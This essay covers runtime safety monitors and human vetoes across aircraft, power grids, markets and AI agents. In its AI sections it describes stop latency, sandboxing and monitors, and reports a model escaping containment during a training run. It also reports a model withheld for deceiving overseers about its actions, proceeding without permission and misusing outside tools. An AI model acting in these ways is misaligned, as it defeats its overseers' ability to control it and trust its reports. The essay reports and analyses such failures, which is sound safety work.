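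At a steady 20 m/s, the car's margin shrinks by 20 meters every second. If α is 0.5 per second, the monitor allows this until the margin is 40 meters, when the car is 80 meters from the wall. By the time the margin is down to 20 meters, it may shrink by only 10 meters a second, so a car still doing 20 m/s would have to brake at half strength. If α is 5 per second, the monitor doesn't intervene until the car is 44 meters from the wall, and then it brakes hard. Whoever sets α therefore decides whether the monitor brakes early and gently or late and hard.

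### The fighter that pulls up by itself

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into the ground, an accident called controlled flight into terrain. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, who studied how test pilots came to trust an automatic system designed to prevent these crashes, give two common causes. Some pilots lose their sense of which way is up. Others lose consciousness in a hard turn, and an alarm cannot help them however early it sounds.

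The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, follows fixed rules and contains no machine learning. The Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin worked on it for nearly three decades, and flight tests on an F-16 began in 2009, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one round of tests included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. The system entered service in 2014.

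The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path is about to touch the ground, the system takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up. FAA VAIL Project's *gcas details* explains that the prediction must describe the escape maneuver, because extending the current flight path gives a different answer. Engineers fly or simulate the maneuver many times and build the prediction from the results.

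A jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s loses 125 meters of height every second. It loses about 210 meters more during a pull-up that bends its path at four times the acceleration of gravity. A system that responds in 0.2 seconds can wait until the jet is about 240 meters above the ground, but a pilot who needs 2 seconds has to start reacting at about 460. Pilots practicing ground attacks go below 460 meters on purpose. Auto GCAS does not intervene until a pilot would no longer have time to recover, so an alert pilot should rarely notice it.

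The designers of the ground collision avoidance system (GCAS) ranked avoiding the ground third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Doing no harm means that the recovery must not injure the pilot, overload the airframe or send the aircraft out of control, and that the pilot can still intervene. The FAA VAIL Project's *gcas introduction* explains that the system does nothing if it cannot establish that there is real danger or that its maneuver would help.

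The order makes sense because of false activations. Pilots who keep getting needless pull-ups will switch the system off and lose its protection. A sudden pull-up can also disorient a pilot who was in no danger. Lyons and colleagues use the term "nuisance budget" for the limited number of needless activations pilots will tolerate. This budget is easy to exceed. A version under test for small civil aircraft activated needlessly on more than 30% of flights, particularly around airports, where aircraft routinely fly close to the ground.

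The maneuver starts without pilot input, but the pilot can override it, according to Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), an article sponsored by the manufacturer. The override is useful against a false activation, for example when the terrain map is wrong, but a disoriented pilot could also cancel a correct recovery. Because the system acts so late, that pilot would have almost no time left to do anything else. Lemoine, a fighter pilot who has experienced disorientation in the F-16, describes a function that also lets pilots start an automatic recovery themselves when they notice they are disoriented.

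Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported that he gave these figures when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. There are more pilots than aircraft because some F-16s have two seats. In 2020 the count was ten pilots and nine aircraft. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk published a forecast that it would save the US Air Force 14 aircraft, 10 people and $530 million over the remaining life of its F-16s. Twelve years later, the number of people saved is already higher than forecast, although the latest count may include other air forces.

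The manufacturer supplied the count of saves, and each one depends on a judgment about what would have happened otherwise. That judgment is easier here than for most safety equipment, because an aircraft diving at the ground with nobody pulling up would very likely have crashed. FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s have had no controlled flights into terrain since they got the system, which is stronger evidence than the saves. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says that 98% of such accidents are preventable.

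Two incidents in Taiwan show the danger of flying F-16s without the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). In December 2025, a pilot blacked out in a hard turn, and his jet fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before repeated radio calls from another pilot woke him, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). A month later, a second pilot disappeared over the sea at night after behaving as though disoriented. Chin (2026), in *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems*, reports that 139 of Taiwan's older F-16s lacked the system, partly because their flight controls are analog and Auto GCAS is digital. The US Navy will begin installing it on two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026).

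### Where the method fails

A monitor protects only against the hazards in its model. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, so it cannot prevent a collision with another aircraft, and its developers built a separate system for that. The two systems can conflict, because a climb away from a ridge may lead toward another jet. The model must also match the aircraft's current condition, because a damaged or unusually heavy jet may be unable to fly the escape path the system calculates.

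Bad data can make the monitor fail even if its model is right. In the braking example, suppose the speed sensor reads 15 m/s when the car is doing 20. The monitor will calculate that it can wait until 24 meters from the wall, and the car will hit at about 13 m/s, or 48 kilometers an hour. A former F-16 instructor quoted by NOWnews warned against blaming the second Taiwanese accident on the lack of Auto GCAS. The pilot had reported a software problem, and Auto GCAS gets its data from the mission computer, so it would have been useless if that computer had failed. A false reading can also trigger an unnecessary override, as it did with MCAS on the 737 MAX.

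Some systems have no safe fallback. Auto GCAS can pull a fighter up to safety because the air above it is usually empty. A well that is losing mud and taking in gas at the same time has no comparable safe state, even with Safe Mode Management. Similarly, stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a database can leave some records in the old location and some in the new one, which may be worse than letting it finish.

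A controller that learns by trial and error while a monitor catches its mistakes may never learn to avoid them. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues tested this in simulations, including a spacecraft docking task, and found that some controllers came to depend on the monitor and behaved unsafely without it. A controller rewarded for speed will stay right at the speed limit if that is the fastest way to dock.

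A learned controller that often runs into its limits depends heavily on a safeguard that engineers designed for rare use. Suppose a monitor fails once in every 100,000 interventions. At that rate, a system that saves about one aircraft a year across the F-16 fleet would almost never fail when needed. A learned controller that runs into its limit 100 times a day would meet a failed intervention about once every three years. Engineers can reduce the problem by penalizing interventions during training, and operators can count them in service. If the count rises, the controller is relying on the monitor more than its designers intended, even if nothing has gone wrong.

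Learned controllers have already flown in orbit. In May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory used one to steer Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that floats inside the International Space Station. That October, a team at the University of Würzburg used another to turn InnoCube, a satellite about the size of a shoebox. Both controllers had learned in simulation, and the tests showed that their training carried over to real hardware. The tests are weak evidence about runtime assurance, since a maneuver that goes well doesn't trigger the fallback. Evidence for the fallback has to come from trials like the 1,600 F-16 recoveries, in which testers deliberately flew toward the limit.

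AI agents that work with software are harder to limit in this way. For a car or a jet, h is a distance that sensors can measure, but nobody has a comparable number for how close an agent is to doing serious damage. Developers instead restrict what the agent can reach by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions, and cutting it off from the internet. These are fixed rules around a learned system, much as in Simplex, but developers can't measure how close the agent is to a gap in the rules, so they can't set a warning based on that distance. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it therefore has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape its restrictions. These tests can find gaps but cannot show that none remain.

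### When a veto is real

A veto gives a person a real choice only if

veto window > time for the notice to arrive + response time + time for the veto to take effect

For the hypothetical operators with a median response time of 12 seconds, a 10-second window would be too short nearly two-thirds of the time, even if notices and vetoes traveled instantly. The designer could truthfully call such a system supervised, even though most of its supervisors could not stop it in time.

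The number of notices per person also matters. If a notice arrives every 5 seconds and takes 20 seconds to consider, one person can judge a quarter of them, and the rest go through by default. Lengthening the window would only build up a queue. To have every notice judged, the operator needs at least four people or a system that sends fewer notices.

The pilots' veto worked as intended, although they did not use it, when a small passenger plane lost cabin pressure in Colorado and Garmin's emergency system took over and landed it near Denver. This was the technology's first use in a real emergency. AIN's *emergency autoland reshapes light aircraft market* (2026) reports that the two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were fully conscious. They could have taken back the controls but left the system on because of the cloud, the ice and the mountains below. They had time to weigh these risks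 because the approach took minutes. An F-16 pilot in the last second before an automatic pull-up has the same formal right to intervene but much less time to decide whether to use it.

A rule can also make stopping the default when people don't respond in time. In August 2026 OpenAI described such a rule for alerts about its models in training. If the responsible team cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, it is expected to pause the activity. Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue suits training runs, because a pause loses little except computing time, but it would be a very bad rule for a fighter aircraft, where pausing could be dangerous.

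### How long it takes to stop

A stop command is useful if little damage happens between the order and the moment the system stops. This delay, the stop latency, was nearly a minute when SpaceX's equipment tried to destroy a Starship in April 2023. The best-documented figure for AI models is OpenAI's. *Control Room*, which describes the company's central system for stopping research jobs, reports that OpenAI can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of deciding to.

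*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room stops a research job. Every job has an identification number, and each time it requests output from a model, the software running that model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system cancels its permission, and the software then refuses every further request. The check follows a fixed rule, although the monitors that raise the alarm are AI models. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

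The number of actions an agent can still take is its rate multiplied by the latency. At one action every 2 seconds, an agent could take 17 more actions in 35 seconds, and a job with 1,000 such agents could take about 17,500. At 10 actions a second, a single agent could take 350. Whether this is tolerable depends on the actions. Seventeen more searches in a sandbox are harmless, but one action can delete a company's backups. Programs that the agent has already started elsewhere may also keep running, because they need no further output from the model.

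The 35 seconds start with the order to stop, as Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* points out, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. An incident at OpenAI in September 2026, before it announced Control Room, shows how long that can be. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it 3 minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Diario TI adds that there was confusion over whether to stop it.

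The table compares the September sequence with what Control Room could have achieved, assuming one agent acts every 2 seconds and the alert comes after the full 15 minutes.

| Sequence | Total time | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 168 min | 5,040 |
| Person orders the stop on seeing the alert | 18 min 35 s | 557 |
| Monitor orders the stop itself | 15 min 35 s | 467 |
| Monitor orders the stop, no latency | 15 min | 450 |

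A fast stop would have prevented about nine tenths of the actions. Cutting the latency from 35 seconds to zero would prevent only 17 more, while an alert 5 minutes earlier would prevent 150. Most of the remaining delay is in detection. A company can also prevent the confusion over whether to stop by naming in advance who may give the order and protecting them from blame if the alert was false.

If Control Room itself breaks down, the software rejects all requests and every connected job stops. Auto GCAS, by contrast, leaves the aircraft alone when it is unclear whether a maneuver is needed. Both choices are reasonable, because stopping a research job unnecessarily loses some time, while pulling a fighter up unnecessarily may injure its pilot. Designers have to decide whether a safeguard should intervene by default, and the answer depends on how much harm an unnecessary intervention would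 do.

### Slow it, limit it or withhold it

When people cannot keep up with a machine, its owner can slow it to human speed, let it act within limits, or not use it. Liu and Xu would give AI full autonomy for routine tasks, require supervision for tasks of moderate risk, and reserve high-risk decisions for people. Reserving those decisions for people suits medical diagnosis but not Auto GCAS, which makes a life-or-death decision because the pilot can't. Liu and Xu's rule is written for AI, and Auto GCAS does not use machine learning, but the same objection would apply to a version that did.

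Ghanem offers a better set of criteria for software, which also works for machines: how bad the consequences could be, whether people can undo them, how urgent the action is, how easily someone can check it, and whether an attacker might exploit it. Urgency can therefore count in favor of autonomy even when the stakes are high. Ghanem still has people set the system's goals, answer for the results, and keep the power to halt it as a last resort.

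Slowing a machine down works only if someone chose its speed, so a company can make an agent wait but cannot slow a falling aircraft. Making the agent wait for a person to review every action takes a lot of time. An agent that acts every 2 seconds performs 1,800 actions in an hour, and a person who spends 20 seconds on each would need ten hours to review them. If only 2% of the actions are irreversible, reviewing just those 36 takes 12 minutes. This requires software that can reliably identify irreversible actions, which is easier for deleting a file than for sending a misleading email.

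A company can also let individual actions run at full speed and slow the larger steps between them. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. These reviews give people days or weeks to think. The company admits that they slow its releases. A competitor that skips such reviews may get ahead, so slowing down is easier when everyone has to do it. Stock exchanges can make all their traders pause at once for much the same reason.

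Letting a system act within preset limits is the best choice for fast physical hazards if engineers can measure the danger, trust the sensors and fall back on something safe. Limits can also allow full speed where mistakes do little harm. In a 2025 contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, which Ghanem cites, AI systems had to find and repair planted software flaws without human help. They found 54 of 63, and judges accepted repairs for 68% of those. A wrong repair in the contest only lost points, but the same systems would need tighter limits, or a person to approve each repair, on a hospital's live network.

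If a hazard is too fast for people and nobody can define a dependable limit, the remaining option is to withhold the system. OpenAI did this with a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in the fall of 2026. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Such behavior undermines the other two policies, because reviewers cannot rely on a false account of an agent's actions, and permission requests are no safeguard if the agent does not make them. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so withholding this one may amount to a delay.

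Withholding a system can also do harm, depending on what people do in the meantime. OpenAI's customers could keep using the previous model. Taiwan's pilots kept flying the older F-16s without Auto GCAS, and in December 2025 a pilot survived only because a colleague kept calling on the radio.

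## When automatic systems act on one another

A safety limit that suits one machine can cause trouble when many machines affect one another. Each machine measures something, such as a voltage, a price or the distance to another aircraft, and acts when the reading crosses its limit. Its action changes what the other machines measure, so their readings may cross their own limits and make them act too. A disturbance can spread this way before anyone understands what is happening, even if every machine is working as designed.

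Suppose ten power plants share a line. Each has a protective relay, a device that disconnects equipment when a reading such as voltage passes a set limit. The first relay acts when the voltage rises by 1 kilovolt (kV), the second at 2 kV, and so on up to 10 kV. A disturbance raises the voltage by 1 kV, and the first plant disconnects. If losing a plant adds 0.8 kV, the total rise is 1.8 kV and no other plant disconnects. If it adds 1.2 kV, the total is 2.2 kV, so the second plant disconnects, then the third, and eventually all ten.

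Testing each relay separately would reveal no fault in either case, because the outcome depends on how strongly each disconnection affects the other plants. Approving devices one at a time therefore does not cover what they will do together. The relays, the trading program and the aircraft equipment in the following cases all followed fixed rules, without machine learning.

### How the Iberian grid collapsed

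On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first there caused by excessive voltage. A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The sequence below comes from the panel's press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), which summarizes the full 472-page report.

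A grid's voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. Spanish wind and solar plants generally ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When such a plant cut its output, it absorbed less, and the voltage rose.

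| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power and voltage swing up and down across Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | A second oscillation, involving much of Europe |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises quickly as large wind and solar plants cut output by about 500 megawatts (MW) |
| 12:32:57 | A relay near Granada disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in several regions disconnect, 928 MW |
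| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

The 500 MW cut alone reduced the absorption of reactive power by about 100 megavars, according to calculations in *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), a paper later revised to include the panel's findings. The Granada disconnection removed another 165 megavars of absorption at once. The relay there measured voltage on the 220 kV side of a transformer, where it was proportionally higher than on the main grid. On the 400 kV side, the voltage was still below 418 kV, well within Spanish limits, according to the grid operator's own account, Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). It rose to 424 kV after the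 disconnection. Some other relays acted at voltages below the level that Spanish rules required plants to withstand, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

Automatic load shedding is a grid's usual last defense. When demand exceeds generation, the frequency falls below its normal 50 hertz (Hz), and relays disconnect customers in steps until supply and demand match again. In Spain, relays disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at 49.5 Hz, another 588 MW at 49.3 Hz, and other customers from 49 Hz. But disconnecting customers also raises the voltage, so each step eased the power shortage while pushing more generators toward their voltage limits. The panel found that load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because its designers had planned for falling frequency, not rising voltage.

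A direct-current line also kept sending 1,000 MW to France while Spain was running out of power. Operators had earlier fixed the flow at that level, a sensible response to the oscillations. But relays disconnected the other lines to France, which kept the collapse from spreading to the rest of Europe. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) reports that France lost about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear plant.

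### What the control room could do

In the half hour before the collapse, control room staff calmed both oscillations by connecting more lines and reducing exports, following a protocol shared by the Spanish and French operators. Both measures raise the voltage. Because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations, staff also switched off some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. They began switching reactors back on once the voltage recovered, and by 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. A person had to decide on and carry out each switching operation. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds.

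Staff had 79 seconds from the start of the rapid voltage rise until the two countries' grids lost synchronism with the rest of Europe. For the first 57 seconds, no large plant disconnected and the main grid's voltage stayed within limits, so staff had little reason to suspect an emergency. They had already asked for a gas-fired plant in the south to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

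People had a better chance to prevent the blackout several hours earlier. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes how a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before. Another unit replaced it overnight, but in the morning Red Eléctrica assessed the grid's security and decided that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. The Spanish government later said the grid had too little voltage control capacity that day, as DW reported, while Red Eléctrica blamed conventional plants for absorbing less reactive power than the rules required. The panel's findings partly support both explanations. Spain's resources for controlling voltage were insufficient, poorly coordinated or too slow, and several large plants met their reactive power target less than 75% of the time.

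### Making the settings fit together

The panel recommended that grid operators switch reactors automatically and that wind and solar plants respond to the voltage itself. These plants could already do so, but Spanish rules did not require it, and UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that Red Eléctrica was waiting for regulators to approve a change. Since 17 March 2026, plants that pass a technical test have been able to follow the operator's voltage instructions in real time, according to pv magazine's *Spain enables 50-plus renewable plants for real-time voltage control* (2026). Acosta's *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (2026) reports that 15 of a possible 32.5 gigawatts had qualified by the end of October. Operators choose the target and the plant's controls act to meet it, so operators still authorize the plant's actions in advance,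 but for short periods at a time.

The panel also wants Spain to keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, like other European countries. Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. This left a margin of 0 to 5 kV between the highest permitted voltage and the level at which plants could disconnect. A 420 kV limit would widen it to 15 to 20 kV. The Granada disconnection raised the local voltage by about 6 kV, which is more than the existing margin but less than half of the wider one. A wider margin would not help plants whose relays act too early, so the panel also told operators to check relay settings and to investigate every unexpected disconnection on ordinary days.

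Spreading responses over a longer period gives slower controls time to react. A cut of 500 MW in 48 seconds is about 10 MW a second. Over ten minutes, the period Red Eléctrica proposed for planned changes in output, the same cut would be less than 1 MW a second.

Relays can also wait longer before they disconnect a plant, but this helps mainly when something else brings the voltage down in the meantime. In simulations by Albustami and Taha, lengthening the relay delay from 0.05 to 0.2 seconds reduced one cascade on a model of the British grid from 17 disconnections to 6, but had little effect on their other test grids. They also adjusted a large American-style model to resemble Spain before the blackout. Most of its plant relays already waited one second, and the region still broke away from the rest of the grid about four seconds after the first disconnection. When they made the plants respond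 to the voltage, none disconnected.

Engineers can find such cascades beforehand only if they simulate all the devices together. Albustami and Taha developed a faster way to do this and tested it on 185 possible disturbances in four grid models. It flagged all 55 that led to further disconnections, with five false alarms. But when they used only voltages from the main grid, they had too little data to assess 98% of the plants, because the relays measure voltage on the plant's own side. Models can also miss much of a disturbance. Near Granada, the panel's static models reproduced only 3 to 4 kV of a 16 to 17 kV voltage rise.

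Joint drills can test the people and equipment that a model leaves out. The panel recommended them for grid operators and power producers. It also recommended realistic tests, every three years, of the plants that restart a grid that has lost all power. After the blackout, several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid failed. In October 2026 Spain's energy regulator warned that nobody had fully tested the restoration process, according to González (2026) in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*.

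### Five seconds without trading

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. In joint findings published that September, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) described a feedback loop between trading programs.

A fund manager had started a program to sell E-Mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, first bought these contracts, then sold them aggressively, and finally traded them back and forth among themselves. The selling program counted all these trades as volume. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one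 minute, its target for the next would be 900. If the high-frequency traders then passed the same contracts around until volume reached 20,000, the target would rise to 1,800, although no new buyers had appeared.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The price then fell 12.75 points in about half a second, Duffy (2010) told the Senate on behalf of CME, the exchange's owner. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased and buying interest had grown, and prices steadied and began to rise. SEC and CFTC (2010) also date the rebound from the pause. The selling program kept running until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on anyone switching it off.

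CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out why a market is collapsing, so much of the benefit probably came from stopping each sale from setting off the next. Programs could then place new orders at prices that were no longer moving. The timing and the known feedback loop make it likely that the pause caused the recovery, though a single case cannot prove it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. The pause covered only the futures. Buyers were disappearing from individual shares at about the same time, and some shares sold for a penny.

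An exchange can pause trading because prices move only when people or programs trade. Grids and satellites can't be paused in this way, because electrical equipment keeps responding to changes in voltage and two satellites on a collision course keep moving. The nearest equivalent on a grid is to disconnect the failing part from the rest, as happened at the French border. Red Eléctrica argues that protective equipment could not have confined the collapse to one part of Spain, because the lines are too interconnected and nobody could have predicted which substations the high voltage would reach.

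### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigator BFU, describes the collision. Both aircraft had the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals. If two aircraft are about to come too close, their TCAS units coordinate by radio so that one issues an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend, which the pilots carry out themselves.

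The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late. BFU reconstructed the last minute second by second.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Someone in the Tupolev's cockpit pointed out that TCAS was instructing the crew to climb, but they kept descending. They did not tell the controller about the contradiction, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The 757's crew followed TCAS and descended too.

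The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS, with the Tupolev climbing and the 757 descending, or if both had followed the controller, with the Tupolev descending and the 757 staying level. They collided because the 757's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller's instruction was reasonable given that the controller did not know what TCAS had told the 757, but it canceled the separation that TCAS had arranged.

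There was no international agreement on which instruction took priority. Under American rules, pilots were to follow TCAS, but the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not address the question, according to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners carrying 677 people had already nearly collided after a similar contradiction.

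The BFU concluded that the only procedure TCAS allows is to comply at once and then tell the controller. Checking with the controller first could use up the time needed for the maneuver, and each crew's instruction works only if the other crew follows its own. In November 2003 ICAO accordingly changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once they report it, the controller may not try to change their path until they say the conflict is over.

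Giving TCAS priority over the controller reverses the usual assumption that a person should be able to overrule a machine. This is justified because TCAS uses more recent information than the controller's radar display and coordinates both aircraft, while the controller has no time to coordinate them by voice. NASA and SpaceX made a comparable choice when they agreed in advance whose satellites would move.

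A priority rule still depends on people following it under stress. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. One crew had begun to follow TCAS but then obeyed the controller instead, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation posted on a pilots' forum by Squawk7777 (2013). TCAS version 7.1, which European rules required on existing airliners by December 2015, is better than earlier versions at detecting that the other aircraft is moving the wrong way, and can reverse its own instruction in response.

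## Records, law and responsibility after the decision

The German investigators could reconstruct the last minute over Überlingen second by second because they had the aircraft's recorders and the radio and radar records from the ground. When nobody approves a decision, records like these are usually the only way to judge it later. Many automatic systems log their actions but not the reasons for them.

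### What to record

An August 2026 opinion piece, The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders*, sets out what such a log should contain. It is about software that shares out satellite services in a crisis, for example by determining whose traffic slows down first. Companies set these priorities months ahead as ordinary configuration, yet they can determine which military unit or hospital network stays connected. Some of this software follows tables of rules, and some of it uses learned models. The author wants at least three things on record:

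- the state the system observed, and how confident it was in that observation
- the options it had, and the score it gave each one
- the version of the model in force at that moment (or of the rules, in a system without a model).

Recorded confidence figures let a reviewer tell a poor decision from a reasonable one based on poor information. Reviewers also need the scores for the alternatives, because they can't judge a choice without knowing what the other options were. Engineers keep adjusting thresholds and retraining models, so the software that investigators examine in June may differ from the version that acted in March.

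A learned controller may turn sensor readings straight into a thruster command without comparing alternatives, leaving no scores to record. Engineers can still save the exact inputs and software version, then rerun the software on those inputs. This reproduces the command only if the software always gives the same output for the same input, or if the record includes any random numbers it used.

The invented record below covers one maneuver by a collision avoidance program with fixed rules. It uses the formula and Starlink's 2026 threshold from the section on satellites, with a combined radius of 10 meters.

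| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time of decision | 06:00 UTC |
| Closest approach | 18:00 UTC |
| Observed state | Predicted miss distance 300 m |
| Uncertainty | 100 m, from a screening message received at 02:00 |
| Option A, hold course | Collision probability 1 in 18,000 |
| Option B, small climb | Miss distance 450 m, probability 1 in 5 million |
| Option C, larger climb | Miss distance 600 m, but a 1 in 200,000 risk with another object |
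| Choice | Option B |
| Rule | Move if the risk exceeds 3 in 10 million, using the least fuel that brings every known risk below that limit |
| Version | Software 4.2, rule set 17 |
| Authority | Head of flight safety approved rule set 17 on 1 May; no hold order from staff |
| Result | Thrusters fired at 10:30 UTC |

Suppose the satellite had instead held its course and collided. A record like this would help investigators identify the cause. If the uncertainty field read 50 meters instead of the true 100, the calculated risk would have been far below the threshold, and the software had applied its rule correctly to bad data. If the version field showed an old rule set with a threshold of 1 in 10,000, somebody had loaded the wrong rules, and a risk of 1 in 18,000 would not have triggered a maneuver. If the data and the rules were both right, the software had failed to follow the rules.

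These records would need little storage. At 5 kilobytes each, records of all 207,152 maneuvers that Starlink made in six months would take up about one gigabyte. Records of decisions not to move would take up more space, but they are just as important, because a missed maneuver is more dangerous than an unnecessary one.

The author thinks suppliers leave such records out because buyers don't ask for them, and proposes that the US Department of Defense write the requirement into its requests for proposals, consider it when choosing a supplier and make the supplier demonstrate it before accepting the system. A second contract term would set priority levels for satellite services in peacetime, with conditions for overriding them and compensation for companies that lose revenue as a result. American telephone networks already have binding priority rules for emergencies. The proposal is sensible,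 but the demonstration should include faulty data and lost sensors, because a log that is complete in normal conditions may have gaps in an emergency.

### Records from a satellite out of contact

In June 2026 The Space Review published a related proposal, called "deferred accountability", for military satellites that jamming has cut off from the ground. The satellite would record every decision it made alone, and the chain of command would audit those decisions once contact returned. The proposal calls for cryptography to make the log tamper-proof. In one common method, each entry includes a short code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code. Anyone who alters an entry must recalculate every later code, and a copy of the latest code kept elsewhere will expose the change.

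This protects the log against tampering but not against a faulty sensor, because the satellite records wrong readings along with right ones. If the satellite is destroyed, its log is lost unless it has already passed a copy to a neighbor. After the Deepwater Horizon sank, investigators had to use an account of flashing lights to argue about whether the disconnect sequence had started. An audit also comes too late to prevent a maneuver from alarming another country, so it cannot replace limits on what the satellite may do while it is out of contact.

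### Why a later explanation may be wrong

A company that has not recorded the scores could use a second AI model to explain a decision afterward. The August article rejects this because the second model gives a plausible account instead of a true one. It infers a reason from the inputs and the action, but several rules can lead to the same action.

Suppose the second model is fitted to 1,000 decisions in which the tracking uncertainty was always 100 meters. Its explanation is that the satellite moves whenever the predicted miss distance is below 441 meters. This rule fits every case, although the software uses the collision probability. In a later case, the uncertainty is 190 meters and the predicted miss distance is 600 meters. Under the rule, the satellite should hold its course, but the software calculates a collision risk of about 1 in 100,000, more than 30 times its threshold, and moves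 the satellite.

Such an explanation is still useful as a hypothesis. Engineers can change one input, replay the decision with the recorded version of the program and see whether the outcome changes as the explanation implies. The tracking condition requires the same test before a system enters service. People also reconstruct their reasons afterward, sometimes wrongly, so human approval does not guarantee a true explanation either, and engineers can't replay a person's decision to check it.

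### Reviewing a sample

Nobody has to read every record to learn something about a system's error rate. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all correct is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of p = 0.001 and a sample of n = 3,000, the chance of finding no errors is about 5%. If reviewers check 3,000 random decisions and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. For Starlink, 3,000 decisions would be about 1.4% of the six-month total. Checking them at five minutes each would take 250 hours, compared with more than 17,000 hours for all 207,152. Two people could finish the sample in just over three weeks.

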